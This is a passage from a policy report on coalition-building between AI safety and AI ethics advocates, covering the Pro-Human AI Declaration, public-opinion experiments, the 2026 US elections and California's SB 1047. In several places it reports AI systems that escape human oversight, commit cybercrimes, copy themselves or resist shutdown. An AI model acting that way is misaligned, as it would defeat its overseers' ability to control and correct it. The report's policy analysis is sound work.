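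Even the least popular principle had the approval of 94% of the 90 participants, who included both progressive organisers and allies of Steve Bannon. That is impressive agreement for such a mixed group, but the organisers chose the participants, and a text that everyone must be able to accept tends to lose its most divisive demands before the final vote.

### What each group obtained

Press reports differ on the declaration's length. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34 principles, but the published text contains 33: seven on keeping humans in charge, six on avoiding concentration of power, seven on protecting the human experience, six on human agency and liberty, and seven on the responsibility of AI companies. The meeting's web page lists a principle on honesty about what AI systems can do twice, which brings its total to 34 and probably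 explains the higher figure.

The safety camp did well in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Besides the prohibition on superintelligence, the declaration requires an off-switch for powerful systems and independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. It also rules out designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Its principle against irreversibly limiting humanity's future options covers the fear of permanently fixed values that Stix and Maas describe.

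The demands that parents' groups got into the text are nearly as specific. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and could not exploit children through emotional attachment. Executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children would face criminal penalties, as would those whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Holding executives criminally liable serves parents and the safety camp equally, and is perhaps the best joint drafting in the text.

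Faith groups get principles against granting AI legal personhood and against letting it replace family and faith communities or curtail religious practice. The other endorsers give up little by accepting these. A safety researcher may even have a separate reason to oppose legal personhood, since a machine with rights would be harder to switch off.

Labour received much less. The preamble warns that machines will replace people "in most jobs", but the principles commit only in general terms to sharing AI's prosperity broadly and seeking democratic support for decisions that transform work. None deals with layoffs, retraining or collective bargaining. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the text, which requires labels on realistic AI-generated content but not a performer's consent before a company copies their face or voice.

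The ethics camp gets only some of what it wants. People would gain rights to see, correct and delete their personal data, including data used to train AI. Investigators would have to be able to establish why a system caused harm and who was responsible, and companies could not use AI as a shield against liability. The principles against monopolies and against undue company influence over regulation resemble the AI Now Institute's criticism of corporate power. But no principle covers discrimination or sexual deepfakes. The labelling requirement comes closest to addressing deepfakes, though it does little for a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

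These subjects did come up in New Orleans. In *Keep the Future Human*, an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson reports that participants discussed deepfakes, job displacement and algorithmic decisions about employment and lending. The Women's Media Center was also on the roster, and its entry gives deepfakes and "nudify" tools as a reason for its interest in AI. Neither Richardson nor Nguyen explains why discrimination and sexual deepfakes didn't get their own principles. Discrimination may have been left out because civil rights enforcement divides the American left and right far more than child protection does. Sexual deepfakes have critics in both parties, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. Some of the gaps may be accidental or reflect a wish to keep the principles general. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed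 that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the only weapons the final text names are weapons of mass destruction.

The preamble partly overlaps with the TESCREAL critique. The institute condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity, and in Hardin's announcement Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attack transhumanism because they trace it to eugenics, while Toscano objects that it would replace the human person and the family. They would disagree about much else, but people can reach an incompletely theorized agreement if they share a conclusion, even when their reasons differ.

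The declaration is uneven by Stix and Maas's standard. A legislator could begin drafting a law from the principles on off-switches, chatbot testing or executive liability, but not from the principle that developers should prioritise "creating authentic value". Even the superintelligence prohibition does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The institute's version adds that signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, which makes the declaration easier to sign but makes it harder to hold signatories to a particular demand.

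### Who signed and who is missing

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists among its endorsers several organisations that work mainly on present harms: TechEquity, Tech Justice Law, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Demand Progress Education Fund. In its entry on the New Orleans roster, Demand Progress called the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" counterproductive for both sides.

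The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) were on that roster too, but neither was among the endorsing organisations in May 2026. The AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute, DAIR, were also absent. An organisation may not have been asked, may avoid signing texts it didn't write, or may leave the decision to its staff, so absence isn't evidence of refusal. The legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project endorsed the declaration as an individual. The conservative Heritage Foundation was also on the roster but not among the endorsers, so the gaps aren't confined to one side of politics. Still, without the ACLU, EPIC, AI Now or DAIR, the institute can't present the declaration as the ethics camp's settled view.

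People who oppose both camps were the most openly hostile. Dawn reports that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

Some signatures also mean less than they seem to. The institute first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity. The list of organisations includes one-person businesses, several duplicates and a German network for research into extraterrestrial intelligence. A campaign's strength depends on how many endorsers have members and will use their own influence to support it, and only a small part of the list qualifies.

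Weingarten told Nguyen why her teachers' federation needed partners. She said it could press for child safety by itself, but lawmakers would feel more pressure from several unions, religious organisations and some allies on the other side of politics. This helps to explain why labour endorsed a text that gave it so little. For her, the declaration started an alliance that she could hope to use later for more specific demands. The declaration leaves open whether the other members would then use their influence on layoffs.

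The institute commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters to show that the principles had support outside the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 80% preferred a vision of AI under human control with strong protections, including 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. However, the favoured statement combined human control, child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, and respondents didn't have to give up one to get another. The poll shows that the package sounds attractive, but it doesn't measure how many people would reject it because of one part, and that number decides the vote in the model.

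### Holding the coalition together

After the launch, different groups promoted the same principles with different arguments. The campaigning organisation Ekō set out to collect a million signatures. Its *Pro Human Declaration* (2026) blames "tech billionaires", names Musk and Altman, and dwells on surveillance, propaganda and children's addiction. Hardin's announcement, written for a wider political audience, quotes Toscano on the family and Aguirre on jobs and concentrated power. The method allows this, since people can agree on a measure for different reasons, but it risks the brittleness that Stix and Maas describe. Someone who joined to stop billionaires from getting richer has promised nothing about superintelligence, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise notes that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

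The institute brought the coalition together again in September 2026 for a Pro-Human Assembly. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists the planned speakers, who included Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Some speakers hoped to make AI an issue in the midterm elections. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reports that Sanders and Bannon called for stronger oversight at the event and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The Assembly did not necessarily persuade her, since some of the most powerful people in AI had endorsed slower development the weekend before.

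Megan Garcia, one of the speakers, addressed the problem of carve-outs directly. Her son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, and she wants Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for "a bad AI law". In the model's terms, she was refusing to let a concession detach her group from the rest of the package. Her refusal matters because a child-safety law is the most obvious concession an opponent could offer. But Garcia speaks for bereaved parents, and the offer would go to legislators. A senator who cares only about child safety could accept it without her.

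### Narrower and broader alternatives

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 had made only one demand, the prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Bannon and Hinton. Less than five months later, the declaration repeated the demand almost word for word as one of its 33 principles.

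Comparing the two texts gives a rough idea of what bundling added. Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice and Richard Branson had already signed the narrow statement, so their names on the declaration are not evidence that the additional principles won anyone over. Bundling more clearly helped with membership organisations such as the teachers' federation and SAG-AFTRA, which now endorsed a superintelligence ban alongside protections closer to their work. But an endorsement of the declaration is less clear than a signature on the statement, which made only one demand, because an endorser may care about two or three principles and merely tolerate the ban.

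Platforms that began on the present-harms side have a different balance of subjects. Encode, a youth organisation that later co-sponsored SB 1047, started in 2020 as a campaign against risk-scoring software in California's courts. Its 2024 platform, *AI 2030*, covers trust, fundamental rights, economic security, autonomous weapons and global cooperation. A single organisation can combine such subjects without needing the agreement of other signatories, such as a conservative broadcaster, but it then has to recruit allies for a text they didn't help write. Encode later endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, so it evidently didn't see the two as alternatives.

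In the *People's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, more than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and civil society groups responded to the Trump administration's own AI plan. They objected to technology and oil companies writing the rules, and raised equality, workers' welfare, air and water as concerns. The environment appears in none of the Pro-Human declaration's principles. Agreeing on it would have been difficult in New Orleans, where the organisers wanted both progressives and Trump's supporters. The groups behind the action plan could include the environment because they were openly opposing the president's policy, but this opposition also gave Republicans little reason to join them.

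The Pro-Human AI Coalition, founded in 2026, is a standing organisation with more than 50 members on four continents. It has a chief executive, an executive director and five areas of work: coordinating policy, designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", cooperating with countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and creating demand for better AI products. Unlike a declaration, it has people whose job is to continue the work after the signing. It has also shifted influence towards the members of its steering committee, which are the Future of Life Institute, the research institute Mila, Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. No union, parents' group or church sits on the committee, although these groups gave the declaration much of its political weight. The plan to build and promote AI systems may also be awkward for allies who joined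 mainly to slow the technology down.

### From a declaration to a lawsuit

Three of the declaration's endorsers, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the Irreplaceable Education Fund as the fourth plaintiff. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of frontier models.

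Public Citizen is a consumer group and Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, but the lawsuit is about catastrophe. In their announcement, the plaintiffs highlight bioweapons and cyberattacks, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), they claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that endangers humanity. The lawsuit unites a broad coalition behind a narrow demand, and it is evidence that some groups on the present-harms side will do more than tolerate the safety camp's agenda, since suing takes far more commitment than adding a signature.

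The blog Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes the legal argument, which rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems recursively improve themselves. The declaration's endorsers had asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, and these plaintiffs argue that existing law already provides grounds for one. As evidence, they quote warnings from the companies' own executives. Critics in the ethics camp had dismissed such warnings as advertising.

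The case faces obstacles that a broad coalition can't remove. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if the practice has cost them money or property, which is hard to show for a disaster that hasn't happened. However, California's Supreme Court has counted staff time that a group diverted to counter a practice as such a loss. A judge also has to decide whether building a frontier model is an unfair business practice, and the number of endorsers has no bearing on that, though a senator may care that teachers, evangelicals and bereaved parents all want the same thing.

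## What the public responds to: experiments, message tests and the 2026 US elections

Joint platforms depend on the public being able to worry about present harms and catastrophic risk at the same time. According to the distraction argument, one worry will crowd out the other. Researchers can test this by showing newspaper readers stories about one kind of risk and then asking how much they worry about the other.

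### Three experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses (recorded them in advance).

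Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Another read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. The main outcomes were participants' ratings of whether AI is capable of causing a given harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

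If headlines about existential risk distract readers from immediate risks, they should lower readers' ratings of those risks. The table shows how many points the headlines moved each rating, with p-values in brackets. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by luck, so the p-values include a correction for that.

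| Rating after existential headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (0.00) | — | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | — | — | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (0.00) | — | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | — | — | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | — | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
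| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | — | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They generally didn't reduce concern about immediate harm, and in Study 1 they increased it slightly.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 was clearly significant before the correction and only just missed the threshold afterwards. It fits the distraction argument, since a biased hiring program may seem a smaller matter to someone who has just read about extinction. Study 3, which had a larger sample, found a small rise. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the studies had different designs. Half of Study 2's participants were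 British, and each participant rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while Study 3's participants rated every statement. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction describes these results better than their title does.

Another weakness of the impact rating is that participants scored existential risks about the same as immediate ones. They probably used the ten-point scale loosely because everything on it sounded serious, rather than believing that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased decisions or misinformation. If so, a shift of less than half a point means little. The other two ratings separate the risks more clearly, because participants considered immediate harms both more likely and more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read.

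Reading about extinction also didn't replace reading other news in these experiments, because the control group read no news at all. But a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story inside. The experiments therefore show how a reader's concern changes after a few minutes with one subject, but not how coverage changes or how years of such stories affect a reader.

### Legislators' time and funders' money

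The experiments also don't cover legislators' time or funders' money, which are scarcer than readers' concern. The evidence on both comes from before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker than experiments.

Foundations appear to have kept funding work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the same group $1.33 million over three years. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so this one may reflect decisions made before the statement. The longer record is similar. Coefficient Giving's safety spending grew quickly while other foundations made their $500 million pledge. If funding for both camps is rising, they are not dividing a fixed sum. But interest in AI rose generally in those years, and we can't know how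 much the ethics camp would have received if no one had mentioned extinction.

Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties also kept introducing bills on present harms, such as deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little effort, so this is poor evidence about whether these issues got the hearings and floor votes that a bill needs to become law.

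A more direct sign of competition is the order in which allies present their demands. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a joint letter to the Senate dated 16 September 2026, after a summer in which, according to the signatories, AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which is best known for its work on children's media. They called for binding safety standards set by government, compulsory independent evaluation of advanced models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They described these demands as the "minimum threshold" for a federal law, and listed additional rules on children's chatbots afterwards, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

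In the letter, groups that work mainly on present harms thus agreed to put catastrophic risk first when addressing legislators. They may have thought that the summer's incidents made it more urgent, or expected help with their own bills later. The letter doesn't show that senators then spent less time on children.

### A test that makes people choose

Campaigners face a similar choice when they write an advertisement, which has room for one or two subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which subjects would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. This technique, called maximum difference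 scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children also scored more evenly than those on any other theme, so the subject seems to appeal to people however campaigners word it. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents more often rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk ranked last.

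The summary overstates this last result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". In the detailed findings, it ranked worst or second worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably change its score. One about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average. Unlucky wording could have lowered the score for existential risk too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than wording overall.

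Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, ranked above inequality, the theme closest to the ethics camp's traditional concerns. None of the six themes was discrimination or sexual deepfakes, so the ranking is not a victory for the ethics camp. Respondents seem to have responded more to dangers they could picture happening to someone they know. Trippenbach and colleagues write that stories of AI bias may feel as abstract to most people as extinction does.

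They offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first fits the evidence badly. Stories about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots are also reminders of death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until such stories spread in August 2025. The third fits better, since any parent can imagine losing a child.

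Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI and has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in showing that the right message can mobilise people. But they say warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to rank last. The larger problem is that the test recorded which messages people found compelling without requiring anyone to sign or write anything. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

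The two studies are compatible. Hoes and Gilardi found that people can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about bias or jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people choose other subjects over extinction when they have to pick one. Neither study tested a message that combines extinction with these other concerns, as a joint platform would. The results suggest that including existential risk would do little to reduce public sympathy for the platform, but that other subjects would make better headlines.

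Trippenbach and colleagues go further and propose mobilising people over jobs and children to create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general, including catastrophic ones. This could make AI a higher priority for the public. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment among important problems. But unlike a declaration that lists both kinds of demand, an advertisement that mentions only jobs does not let people see what else they are supporting.

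### What the polls of 2026 add

The message test took place nine months before the incidents of summer 2026, which gave the public examples of AI systems escaping control. Those incidents might have made catastrophic risk easier to picture and so moved it up the ranking. Pollsters could check this by offering people the same choice before and after the incidents, but the best-known polls of the year did not do so.

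The Future of Life Institute's poll for the Pro-Human declaration came too early, in February, and asked people whether they agreed with principles, not which danger worried them most. Still, 83% of the likely voters in the sample agreed that powerful AI systems need a mechanism for shutting them down promptly, and 76% opposed systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown. Both figures are close to the 77% who wanted to stop companies exploiting children through emotional attachment, given the margin of error of 4.7 points. The superintelligence ban had 69% in favour and 9% against.

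The safety camp's remedies therefore look far more popular than its warning about extinction. People who think extinction is a remote risk may still think a machine should have an off-switch. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, which described no tradeoffs for any principle.

*The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's November exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is hard to compare with the low priority people gave AI in 2025, because Seismic had asked them to rank AI among other problems, while NBC asked about AI itself. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, whose effects on electricity bills and water worry many people who have no opinion about chatbots. The figure therefore doesn't show whether voters were thinking of lost jobs, higher bills or rogue AI systems.

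### The subjects that campaigners chose

Candidates and their supporters focused on much the same subjects as the message test. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) found Democratic candidates appealing to parents' fears about screen time and mental health as early as February. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, combined a ban on phones in classrooms with limits on what chatbots could claim to be. *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a campaign guide by the Center for Humane Technology, a group that criticises the attention economy, advised candidates to connect AI with jobs, energy bills and children's futures.

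Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money to candidates' campaigns. The technology industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, wanted a single federal law to replace state rules. On the other side, former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, set up two super PACs to support candidates of both parties who favoured stricter rules, as Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes.

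Guardrails Alliance came closer to a joint platform. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that it launched in June as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions. In *Who we are*, the group describes itself as a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives with a history in civil rights. Its case to the public has separate headings for accountability, money in politics, workers, children and local communities, but none for extinction or discrimination, the most distinctive subjects of the two camps it brings together.

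Safety groups had already accepted such a division of labour in April. In The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), 14 organisations concerned with child safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety asked five named Democrats, among others, to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. They argued that the super PAC was connected to the Trump administration and that its plans would wipe out state laws protecting children. Safety researchers could agree with both arguments, and a Democratic congressman could find the Trump connection embarrassing without believing in rogue AI.

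Campaigners' statistics need more care than their choice of subjects. The Center for Humane Technology tells candidates that seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, while Guardrails Alliance puts the figure at 49%. Different wording or dates may explain the gap, but only the first figure would let a candidate claim majority opposition.

In October, the advocacy group Guardrails Action and its allies warned politicians in a letter to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez in California, who was one of the five named in the April letter.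 Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported that the money would go to digital, YouTube and streaming television ads, but did not say what the ads would be about.

Unlike the Pro-Human declaration, the October letter came with a penalty for refusing. But $1.2 million across three races was small compared with the more than $140 million that Leading the Future had raised, so most candidates could reasonably have doubted that they would ever face the penalty.

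### Whether AI decided any votes

The first widely watched contest went badly for supporters of regulation. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the state's law on frontier models, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future had made him its first target and could present his defeat as a warning to other legislators. But the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules, because it comes from one Manhattan district where they were also choosing among several Democrats with different records and supporters.

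In contrast, by November all 11 candidates targeted by two similar super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had lost. Gage classes the two as "AI populists", separate from the AI safety and AI ethics factions. The populists and safety groups together spent $44.4 million through super PACs, against $27.9 million from the industry's side, despite Leading the Future's larger fund. Gage does not list the ethics faction among the three that spent serious money. So voters heard about many present harms during the campaign, but mostly from populists, who focused on jobs, children and electricity bills rather than the bias and surveillance that ethics researchers study.

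The record of 11 wins out of 11 proves less than it appears to, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and several Republicans in competitive districts would have lost without any advertisements about AI. A super PAC that wants a reputation for beating candidates also has a reason to choose opponents who are already likely to lose. Gomez's defeat is somewhat better evidence. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, so a national swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain the result, though a swing to the left among Democratic voters could.

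Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the wider result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to the party's use of growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI played a role but did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll is compatible with Hashim's view, because its 56% could include people who called AI a major factor but would have voted for the Democrat anyway because of prices. Showing that AI changed the outcome would require evidence that people switched sides or turned out because of it.

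The ballot measures are the clearest case, because voters decided a specific question without having to choose a party. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, spread over ten states, went against the industry. These votes were about land, water and electricity, and residents might have treated any large industrial site the same way. The votes may still slow AI development more than many declarations have. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American data centre expansion. A safety advocate who wants AI companies to slow down may welcome that. But the voters did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a legislator could satisfy them by moving the data centre to another county.

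## California SB 1047: a narrow catastrophic-risk bill with a broad coalition

Two years before those elections, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk with support from many groups mainly concerned with other issues. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Assembly approved the final version by 48 to 16 in late August, and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, within weeks of signing more than a dozen other AI bills.

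### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models. Until 2027, it would apply to anyone who spent over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or over $10 million retraining such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from June, estimates that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the main computing threshold. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

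Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms to public safety of comparable severity. Developers were not responsible for harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

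Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

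The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these rules. The main civil penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, far less than the damage from a $500 million disaster. The Attorney General could also claim damages, including punitive damages, which were the greater financial threat. The bill didn't give victims a new right to sue.

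Under the bill, companies could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for doing so. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same protection. The bill also protected employees who reported a dangerous model too small for its other rules to cover.

The legislature also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power. A 14-member consortium would design it, with members from groups including universities, labour organisations, ethicists and consumer advocates. CalCompute was the part of the bill closest to the ethics camp's interest in who controls the technology, but work on it would begin only if a later budget funded it. The bill set no such condition for the nine-member board that would approve the rules for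 frontier models. The board had reserved seats for the AI industry and for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but none for labour or civil rights.

The bill did not regulate bias, job loss or deepfakes. Its definition of critical harm would not have covered a hiring program that rejected thousands of qualified women or an app that made sexual images of schoolgirls. The coalition behind the bill brought the two agendas together, but CalCompute was the only provision that did so.

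### How the coalition grew

The bill's three sponsors already had different interests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the campaigning arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Encode Justice, since renamed Encode, was the youth organisation that began by campaigning on risk-scoring software in the courts. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy, and CalCompute gave it a separate reason to take part. When Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in 2025, the affiliated Economic Security Project described CalCompute before the safety rules in its announcement.

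Most of the 39 supporters listed in the Assembly committee's June analysis were AI safety groups, small technology companies and investors. The list already included the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation, but the analysis doesn't give their reasons. By September the coalition was much broader. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors list the California Federation of Labor Unions, unions of food workers and ironworkers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW), parents, youth leaders and more than 180 artists.

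Several of these groups wrote to Newsom, and their letters show how far they had adopted the safety camp's argument. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) quotes three of them. SAG-AFTRA's leaders described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, but said they knew the dangers of AI from members who had suffered pornographic deepfakes and the theft of their likenesses. A developer could have complied fully with SB 1047 and still released a model that made such deepfakes. The union's argument works better as one about trust, because companies that have failed to prevent familiar harms are a poor choice to police themselves on larger ones.

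NOW also combined the two. Its president, Christian Nunes, cited experts' warnings and wrote that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She told The Verge that the bill was part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. This second argument is stronger, because a cyberattack on the power grid would not obviously harm women most. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, relied more on the risk of catastrophe. It warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which guardrails would come too late. Its president, Valerie McGinty, compared this with social media, whose harm to children had proved hard to reverse.

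ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, centered its argument on the same comparison. Its director, Ailen Arreaza, wrote that parents were "always playing catch up" on social media and gun violence, and that Newsom had a rare chance to act before the worst happened. The only AI danger she named was "large-scale risks to society". She didn't mention chatbots, which became parents' main complaint about AI a year later.

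On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians published their own letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024), they thanked Newsom for signing bills that protected artists, then asked him to sign SB 1047, which they said was "about protecting everyone". They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction. Of all the new allies, they relied most exclusively on the risk of catastrophe, although their industry had perhaps the most immediate grievance against AI.

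The bill's supporters did not all share the same beliefs. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* quotes the comedian Adam Conover, who endorsed the bill but dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". He thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. This is a simple case of an incompletely theorized agreement, since Conover and the Center for AI Safety both wanted the bill signed, but for reasons that partly contradict each other.

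The sponsors recruited some of this support. On a campaign page headed *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to record short videos, offered to draft the scripts, and said Newsom was under pressure from "Big Tech". A celebrity who reads such a script may know little about frontier models. One of the signatories wrote the artists' letter, however, according to The Verge, which also reports that SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill that didn't directly concern its industry. The sponsors also counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition by Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of technology companies.

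### Civil rights groups and AI ethics researchers

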